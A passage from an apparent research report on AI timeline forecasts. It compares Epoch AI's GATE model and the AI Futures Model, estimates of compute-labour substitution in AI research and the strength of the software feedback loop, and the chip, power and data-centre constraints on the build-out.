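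With the settings Davidson chose in 2023, the model's median date for AGI was 2040. Compute and algorithms then grew faster than he had expected, and using the newer growth rates in the same equations moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of about a decade came from inputs that a forecaster has to supply from outside the model, and three years of data were enough to prove the original guesses wrong.

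The treatment of money and factories is another weak point. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Epoch AI's model, thought it was better than Davidson's at showing how AI earns money and how that money pays for more chip factories.

### GATE

*GATE*, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, simulates a world economy that invests in chips, chip research and software research. These investments determine effective compute, which is split between training and inference. More training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and more inference adds "digital workers" to the tasks it can already do. Their work raises economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

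The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose this share starts to rise at 10³⁰ FLOP and full automation needs 10³⁴ FLOP, a 10,000-fold gap. Each tenfold increase in compute then automates another quarter of the tasks that AI could not do at the start. Running a model for longer on each task can replace some training. On one plausible setting, 100 times more inference compute has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training compute, but this substitution only works over a few factors of ten.

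#### What limits the build-out

GATE's research equations have the same form as Jones's, with money as the research input. They also allow for ceilings on software and hardware efficiency. When efficiency has gone through half the doublings between its starting level and its ceiling, it grows half as fast as it would without the ceiling.

In Epoch AI's model, the main limit on compute growth is the high cost of expanding quickly. Epoch AI sets the exponent in the formula for this adjustment cost above 2 because chip factories take so long to build. For example, with an exponent of 3 and an adjustment period of one year, adding as much compute in a year as the world already has raises the cost per chip to 2.3 times that of a slow expansion. Adding three times the world's existing compute raises it to 7 times, so three times as much new compute costs nine times as much in total. Old chips also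 drop out of use at about 30% a year.

In Cotra's model, twice the money always buys twice the compute. Here, a dollar spent during a rush buys less compute than the same dollar spread over several years, which could matter a great deal for a forecast that relies on a sudden jump in investment.

#### A planner who knows the future

Investors in Davidson's model react to developments, whereas GATE's baseline has a single "social planner" who makes every investment decision to benefit the average household. The planner knows in advance how much compute each further step of automation will take. This setup is a standard simplification in economics, and Epoch AI chose it partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete.

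Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model's planner would optimally invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The planner spends this much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI will eventually do all of their work, bringing that date forward is worth an enormous sum.

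In *GATE*'s default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it called a similar result, in which AI immediately takes 20% of world output, unrealistic, and it advised against reading the results as precise predictions.

The model has optional add-ons that make investors more cautious. One reduces the benefit that developers expect from research, because competitors and customers get much of the gain. Potlogea and Ho found that it barely changed the initial investment. Adding uncertainty about whether full automation is possible had a larger effect, lowering investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above anything observed. They say they can't tell which missing factor explains the rest of the gap. They treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but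 say investors may be aware of something the model leaves out.

The second reading seems safer for forecasting dates, because a model this far off on present investment is unlikely to be accurate about when the resulting compute arrives. With median parameters it puts AGI in 2034, but its planner spends early and never has to raise money, so it should tend to reach AGI sooner than real companies would.

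The uncertainty option makes spending depend on what investors have learned so far. Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks. Until AI reaches 30%, the pessimistic and optimistic views predict the same results, so even years of steady progress are no reason to change the odds. Once AI passes 30%, the pessimistic view is wrong, and the planner revises the whole investment plan. A forecaster who extrapolated spending from the earlier years would miss the change.

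#### Criticism from both sides

Some AI researchers object that GATE is too conservative about software. In the model, AI systems improve algorithms only indirectly, by making the economy richer, which increases spending on research. Potlogea and Ho explain that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. GATE's structure therefore rules out a software feedback loop inside a single company, just as Cotra's model rules out feedback of any kind.

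Economists have worried more about bottlenecks. The parameter for how well tasks substitute for one another defaults to −0.65, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. At that value, growth in automated work adds less and less to output unless the remaining work grows too. Potlogea and Ho expected this to restrain growth more than it did. In their default simulations, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They report that even much stricter values typically don't prevent a large acceleration.

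Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objects that the parameter never changes. AI may at first make experienced workers more valuable by doing routine tasks for them, and later replace them. He suspects that many of the qualitative predictions would not hold if the parameter changed over time. The paper acknowledges that the real pattern is probably richer and leaves that to later versions of the model.

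Golub also asks how much the conclusions would change if today's steady growth in efficiency were the early part of an S-curve. Users can partly test this with the optional ceilings, but they have to choose where to set them. A ceiling below the compute requirement could change the date a lot, while one far above it could have little effect.

A planner cannot represent rivalry either. Golub points out that companies may overinvest in the short run if they expect the winner to have a monopoly, and that developers ignore the risks their products impose on others. The paper acknowledges that real companies might hold back a new capability or rush it out for competitive reasons, which its planner does not do.

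The user sets all government policy in the model, and can cap the size of training runs or tax chips to see how automation changes. This is useful for comparing policies. But governments in the model don't tighten their rules in response to more powerful AI, so if the user sets no cap, training runs stay uncapped however capable AI becomes.

*GATE* also does not model training data or electricity separately, and its single measure of effective compute leaves out delays in moving data between chips. The paper cites work suggesting that these delays could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. In its review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI listed calibrating the model with real-world data among the tasks still to do.

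### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released its model in December 2025. It is narrower than GATE. It follows the leading AI company instead of the world economy, and its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The software loop works as follows:

1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve.
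2. Human and AI labour combine across the tasks. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about a third, so the tasks that AI does badly hold back the rest. Coders working in parallel also get in each other's way, and four times the labour makes the work only about twice as fast.
3. Coding labour combines with experiment compute to determine how many experiments the company can run. The elasticity here is about 0.87, which lets labour replace compute to some extent.
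4. The company's "research taste", its skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, multiplies the value of those experiments.
5. An equation like Jones's converts the result into better software. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives the new effective compute.

Once AI does all the coding, adding more coders helps little because experiments still need chips. Research taste then becomes the main source of acceleration. If each doubling of effective compute improves taste by more than β doublings, the loop accelerates through better taste alone. This happened in 38% of simulations run with the December settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the one before, which resembles the slowing case in the table above.

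#### Investment as an input

The modellers supply projections of the company's compute and staff growth as inputs, so success does not bring in money for more chips. They also fix the shares of compute that go to training, experiments and running AI coders. The simulated company does not plan ahead or move chips from coding to experiments when experiments become more valuable, though a real company would probably do both.

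The AI Futures Model includes the software loop missing from GATE but omits GATE's chip loops. Its builders adjust for this by hand. In December, Lifland's simulations gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of an Automated Coder. He raised this to 60%, largely because AI might also speed up chip research, chip production and the wider economy. This large correction of 17 percentage points rests on his judgement of how loops outside the model would work.

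#### The shape of the curve

The original version estimated the compute needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. This requires assumptions about what time horizon counts as full automation of coding and how the trend continues until it reaches that horizon, both of which are uncertain. The modellers preferred a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less additional effective compute than the last.

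This choice affects the forecast more than almost anything else in the model. The Automated Coder arrives in 2029 under the December settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's builders. Switching to an ordinary exponential trend delays it to 2034, but an exponential trend with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, moves it back to 2030.

This argument began with the group's earlier model, which accompanied *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence. "Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, so it describes many different curves. Critics showed that two such curves, each with three adjustable parameters, could fit METR's data closely. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months that year.

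The modellers reply that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually turn upwards if such an AI is ever built. This is a fair point, but it doesn't establish when the curve turns. A few years of data can't establish that either, and the date the model predicts depends on it.

#### What better modelling did to the date

The same earlier model had a mistake in its equation for algorithmic progress. The equation implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This amounts to setting β to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. The modellers say they hadn't realised this, and they corrected it in December 2025.

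The correction and other changes moved the date for a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, from January 2027 to December 2031 when both models ran on median parameters. About two of these five years came from a smaller speed-up by AI before that milestone, with changes that included diminishing returns, a bug fix and a less optimistic way of estimating the speed-up from intermediate systems. Adding experiment compute as an input and projecting slower growth in compute and staff each added about a year. Revised parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend, made up the rest.

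About three of the five years came from changing how the model treats the interaction between AI labour, compute and the difficulty of research. The modellers say that the improved modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. This is one of the few cases where we can see by how many years these interactions shift a forecast, though only within a single group's model.

#### The August 2026 revision

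In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reduced their reliance on time horizons and added two other ways to estimate the compute needed for an Automated Coder. One uses AI company revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer uplift, and they give a simple version of that method in which (uplift − 1) grows exponentially.

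Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A present uplift of only 1.2 would delay that date by a year, while a doubling time of 3.5 months would move it up to November 2027.

The definition of the milestone matters much less than it did with time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the full model's median case, adds less than four months. But current uplift is hard to measure, and the result still assumes that it will keep growing exponentially.

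The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues regard as somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement would be more convincing if separate groups had made the estimates.

Their final forecasts for the Automated Coder, after adjustments by hand, show how much room the shared model leaves for disagreement.

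| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are just over two years apart, but the 90% dates are 40 years apart. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland moved his forecast later to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately.

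The revision also adds a lag to the software loop. Better algorithms now take effect only after the company has used them in a training run, whereas in the earlier version each discovery helped with the next one immediately. The lag makes a very fast acceleration less likely.

#### No deliberate slowdown

All of these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues clarified this in August. Their forecasts therefore exclude any substantial deliberate slowdown by governments or companies.

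This makes the medians easy to misread. Suppose someone accepts Kokotajlo's 50% chance by November 2027 but also sees a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that date. Their overall probability is 0.6 × 50%, or 30%. A slowdown is also more likely if AI is advancing quickly enough to frighten people, so its probability depends on the forecast it is meant to correct.

A delay in automating coding could also change the speed of later progress. In the AI Futures Model, simulations with an early Automated Coder also tend to have a fast transition to superintelligence, partly because the modellers assume that coding ability and research taste improve together. Kokotajlo isn't sure that this is right. He suspects that if automation comes late, the transition might be extremely fast, because companies would by then have accumulated vast amounts of compute, a stock of unused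 potential called an overhang. If he is right, a five-year delay to the Automated Coder would delay superintelligence by less than five years.

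## Statistical estimates of how the drivers depend on each other

The models above give different dates partly because their builders disagree about whether abundant AI research labour can make up for scarce compute. Those who expect fast progress think extra researchers, human or AI, would get more out of each experiment by choosing and designing it better. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments. Economists have a standard measure of how easily one input can replace another, and a few researchers have tried to estimate it for AI research.

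### The elasticity of substitution

The usual tool is a constant-elasticity production function, or CES. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

research effort = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each measured as a multiple of its present level, so research effort starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company minimising its costs would raise its ratio of compute to labour if wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute. At σ = 0 the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K × L).

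Suppose compute stays fixed and AI multiplies research labour by 100. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and research effort is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 0.01), or about 2. If σ is 2, r is ½ and research effort is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 23 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

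When σ is below 1, adding labour alone can never raise research effort above 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5, this ceiling is 2, and a hundredfold increase in labour almost reaches it. At 0.87, the AI Futures Model's default, the ceiling is about 100, and even a 10,000-fold increase in labour raises effort to less than a quarter of that. So a σ below 1 doesn't by itself mean that compute will hold research back much in the next few years.

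Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ implies for the software loop if compute stays fixed and AI can fully replace human researchers. In the equation for algorithmic progress, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder further gains become. If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when λ exceeds β. If σ is 1 and the weights are equal, explosive progress requires λ to be more than twice β, because half of the research input isn't growing. If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, so that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

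### Evidence from four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute. Their 27 yearly observations run from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the companies were minimising their costs, the rise in compute per employee shows how readily they could substitute compute for staff. For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and compute per employee rises a hundredfold, σ is 2.

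One version of the analysis measures research compute in FLOP. The other measures it in frontier experiments, meaning the number of training runs at the scale of the company's biggest models that the research compute would allow. This version assumes that researchers need larger experiments as the models get larger.

An invented example shows why it matters how compute is measured. Suppose that over some years wages double, the price of a FLOP falls to a quarter, the largest training run grows 100-fold, and a company spends a shrinking share of its research budget on wages. Measured in FLOP, labour has become eight times as expensive relative to compute, and the company has shifted its spending towards compute, as it would if compute could replace people. Measured in frontier experiments, compute has become 25 times as expensive while wages have only doubled, yet the company spends a growing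 share of its budget on experiments. That is how it would behave if labour were a poor substitute for experiments, just as households spend a larger share of their budget on heating when fuel prices rise because they have no good alternative.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted compute in FLOP. At that value, a hundredfold increase in labour would increase research effort 35-fold. When they counted compute in frontier experiments instead, their estimate was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing to research effort.

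The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which would make the rest nine times as large. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

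The two versions still gave conflicting results when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024, started in 2020 or used only DeepMind's data. However, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, the value at which the condition for an explosion changes.

The first version uses better data. But if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should have made no difference, and instead it reversed the answer. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how well small experiments predict full-scale results. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. This is a one-time gain unless researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests, which AI researchers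 might do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the problem out of its model but acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour.

### A test with AI labour

Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion also assumes that AI labour is as good as human labour. METR tested this in 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model faster. According to The Decoder, contributors' 82 improvements had together given a 33-fold speed-up. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, though it stressed that this was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version.

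The AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents' performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. If this is right, a hundred times as many agents would be worth much less than a hundred times as much human labour, even with unlimited chips. But this evidence comes from one task, and a better model could find improvements that these agents can't.

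### Whether better algorithms need more compute

An algorithm may save more compute in a large training run than in a small one. If so, companies need to keep scaling up to get the full benefit of the algorithms they have already discovered, in addition to any compute researchers need to discover better ones.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They removed or replaced one modern component at a time in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including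 the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so estimates that combine gains measured one at a time can be much too high. Even with published figures for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better training data, the total stayed below 100.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, adds a factor of 3.7 and also matters more at large scale. The remaining improvements add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied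 together, these gains come to about 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

The extrapolation is long because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by 2023 standards. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers but have done little of this work for LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in scaling between the designs by 25%. However, they ran no experiments on data, and their analysis stops at 2023, before companies began to train models to reason at length.

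Their result also makes it harder to define a rate of algorithmic progress. Consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, a more efficient kind of transformer, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. The algorithm doesn't change, so the 63% comes entirely from larger training runs. That figure assumes compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models. If compute doubled half as often, the figure would be about 28%, and if compute stopped growing, it would be zero.

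This suggests that much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from growth in compute, and that a chip shortage would slow both. Cunningham and colleagues raise another possibility, that researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and had no reason to look for other kinds. If chips stayed scarce for years, researchers or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical data can't rule this out, because leading companies have never had to work that way for long.

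### How much compute innovations took to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute was needed to develop 36 innovations in pre-training, the main phase of training, that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP used in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware.

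Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculations, so their inventors didn't have to train a model to check the result, though some needed thousands of chips to test at scale. For the rest, the FLOP used rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold a year, but the computing a dollar buys rose only 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more.

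Barnett then estimated that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. So would a cap of eight H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. He concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But if the trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, so the same caps would then be more restrictive.

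These figures cover only published experiments. They leave out failed ideas, earlier work that an innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale, all of which could use far more compute. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would probably have used their compute more carefully. Barnett also had no access to the internal innovations of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he counted minor and major improvements equally.

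The last of these limits matters because Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress to two innovations, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, so a cap would hardly have affected them. The work behind Chinchilla scaling took about 10²³ FLOP, over 2,000 times as much. The transformer was the most valuable discovery on the list and took among the least compute to discover, but companies needed very large training runs to get most of its value. A compute shortage might therefore delay the benefits of the next transformer without preventing its invention. It could also keep researchers from recognising it, since an algorithm that excels at large scale may look ordinary in a small test.

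### Why several explanations fit the same trend

The drivers grew together, so their effects are hard to separate, which economists call an identification problem. If experiment compute, research staff and algorithmic efficiency had each tripled every year, every explanation in the table would fit that history perfectly. The last two columns show the yearly efficiency gain each explanation predicts, once the gain has settled, if compute growth then slows from 3-fold to 1.7-fold a year, or if AI makes research labour grow tenfold a year.

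| What drives algorithmic progress | Yearly gain so far | If compute growth halves | If research labour grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Labour alone | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Compute and labour equally | 3 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| The passage of time | 3 | 3 | 3 |

More years of the same trend would not help choose between these explanations. Causation can also run the other way, because better algorithms attract investment that pays for more compute and staff.

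Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute alone drives algorithmic progress, but their empirical check did not cover what makes algorithms improve. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods were nearly the same. The time horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. This supports their separate assumption about how compute affects capability when the algorithm stays the same, though they note that alternatives to their model would fit equally well.

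If researchers became more productive for some unrelated reason, companies might pay them more and also give them more compute, which Whitfill and Wu could mistake for compute replacing expensive labour. To deal with this, they used the general level of skilled wages in each company's location, which should affect its costs but not its research methods. The estimates barely changed, at 2.77 and 0.13, but this adjustment doesn't resolve whether to count compute in FLOP or in frontier experiments.

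Researchers also disagree about how fast algorithms have improved. They usually can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from the gains in capability that growth in compute doesn't explain. Any error in estimating compute therefore causes an error in estimating algorithmic progress, and companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 2.1-fold a year up to 2023. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate is about threefold, Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5-fold, and in 2026 Anson Ho suggested tenfold. Over five years, the lowest estimate compounds to a factor of about 40 and the highest to 100,000. The estimates differ partly because the two lower ones cover pre-training and the two higher ones cover the whole training process.

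An experiment could separate the drivers better than more trend data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each research team gets. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track researcher headcount, how they use their compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour.

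### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by estimating the strength of the software loop as a whole. They don't need to know σ for this, because they need only the present effect of more capable AI on research, whatever the reason for it. They multiply three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability.

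If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute.

The first number, λ/β, is estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to grow about threefold a year, which gives 1.

For the third number, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Across models, each doubling of training compute goes with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points. If doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, the third number is 6.5, since 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5. Findings by Gundlach and colleagues cast some doubt on this assumption, because an algorithm that depends on scale can't be equivalent to a fixed amount of extra compute.

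The loop is therefore self-sustaining if the second number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this estimate Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

No study has measured this effect directly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the loop strength about 0.6. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required about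 a 12-fold gain.

The 9% is probably too high as an average because it relies on the engineers' own impressions and treats a gain in their productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although research also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight in research is also a third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

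But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose productivity had risen to only 1.4 times its starting level after the first eight points and to four times that level after the next eight. Each point in the second half would then have raised productivity by about 13%, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

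The threshold also depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, and only the estimate of algorithmic progress varies.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.7 | 23% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.0 | 15% |
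| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold figure, 9% per point would be enough for a self-sustaining loop. But that figure is more recent, and research effort may also have grown faster lately, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

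A self-sustaining loop might also do less to bring AGI closer than it seems to. The loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms, such as writing code and solving well-defined optimisation problems. Cunningham and colleagues think these could improve rapidly before broader abilities do, because an AI can easily check whether a program runs faster but not whether a business plan is sound. AI could then progress rapidly on coding tests but much more slowly on the other work that most definitions of AGI include.

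The calibration leaves out the slower financial loop. Cunningham and colleagues' full model adds the strengths of the software and financial loops, so if the software loop is at 0.6, the financial loop would have to be at 0.4 for the two together to be self-sustaining. The team found no good estimate of how much extra funding a given gain in capability brings an AI company.

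## Chips, power and money

A full turn of the financial loop can take years. An AI company that expects to sell more raises money from investors, then orders chips or signs a contract with a cloud company that will buy them. Somebody has to build a data centre and connect it to a power supply. The chips can't train a model or earn any money until engineers have installed them and got them running reliably.

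### The delay at each step

A small project can rent existing chips, but larger ones have to wait for new chips, then new buildings, and eventually new chip factories. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long these steps take.

| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
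| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expanding an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The power estimates are somewhat optimistic, since large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle*, a primer from the consultancy Creative Strategies, gives a backlog of two to three years for gas turbines and about the same for grid access. It also warns that many grid contracts may never lead to a connection.

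Companies can work on several steps at once, so the total time depends more on the slowest step than on the sum of all the steps. Suppose a building takes 24 months, its grid connection 30 months and its chips 6 months. The compute is ready after about 30 months. If the utility finishes the connection in 18 months instead, the company gains only 6 months, because it still has to wait for the building.

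The final step, from delivered chips to paying customers, is short but expensive. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 2027 AI Cash Crunch Will Be ‘Nuts’* (2026) reports Musk's warning that a few months' delay at this stage could leave the industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2027. An analyst quoted there thought the problem was real, but noted that Musk's own company, SpaceX, rents out compute and would benefit if smaller rivals lost their funding. One of those rivals, Iren, had its financing in place, but a customer's design change and suppliers' schedules pushed its revenue target from the end of the year to January or February. Such delays also make finance scarcer, because the same loan has to cover a longer wait.

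### How one shortage replaces another

The scarcest input determines how much compute is usable. The industry usually measures a data centre's size by the electricity it can draw, in gigawatts (GW). If companies have enough chips for 20 GW of data centres but enough powered buildings for only 15 GW, another 10 GW of buildings would add only 5 GW of usable compute, because the chips would then run out.

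The main shortage has already changed several times. According to Creative Strategies, companies planned mainly around the supply of AI chips for two years, then shifted their focus to energy. In *Datacenters 2027* (October 2026), Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, wrote that memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027–28, as new data centres opened faster than chip makers could fill them. By November, Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* named capital and politics as the main constraints.

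AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast and expensive. Electronic Design's *What Happens When Hyperscalers Take Their Foot Off the Accelerator?* (2025) reported that demand for AI memory had caused shortages of other kinds of memory and raised their prices. Castellano, who writes an investor newsletter, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that memory would make up over 30% of the cost of Nvidia's AI systems by the end of 2026 and over 40% during 2027. If the prices of other parts stay the same, a rise in memory's share from 30% to 40% makes the whole system 17% more expensive. A company with a fixed budget can then buy 14% fewer systems, even if it can get all the memory it wants.

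### The build-out in late 2026

Satellite images give the most direct view of construction. The data company Cleanview reported in *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) that the United States had 58 GW of data centres under construction in November 2026, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. It estimated that the projects started in 2026 would cost about $1 trillion to build and equip.

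Developers started building 11.7 GW of data centres in the second quarter and 8.4 GW in the third, a fall of 28%. In October alone they started another 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record. Three very large buildings accounted for more than a third of that, so a month's delay at a few sites can make the totals look like a boom or a slump. Cleanview also points out that a data centre opening today reflects a decision made two years ago. A fall in construction starts late in 2026 would therefore reduce usable compute mainly in 2028.

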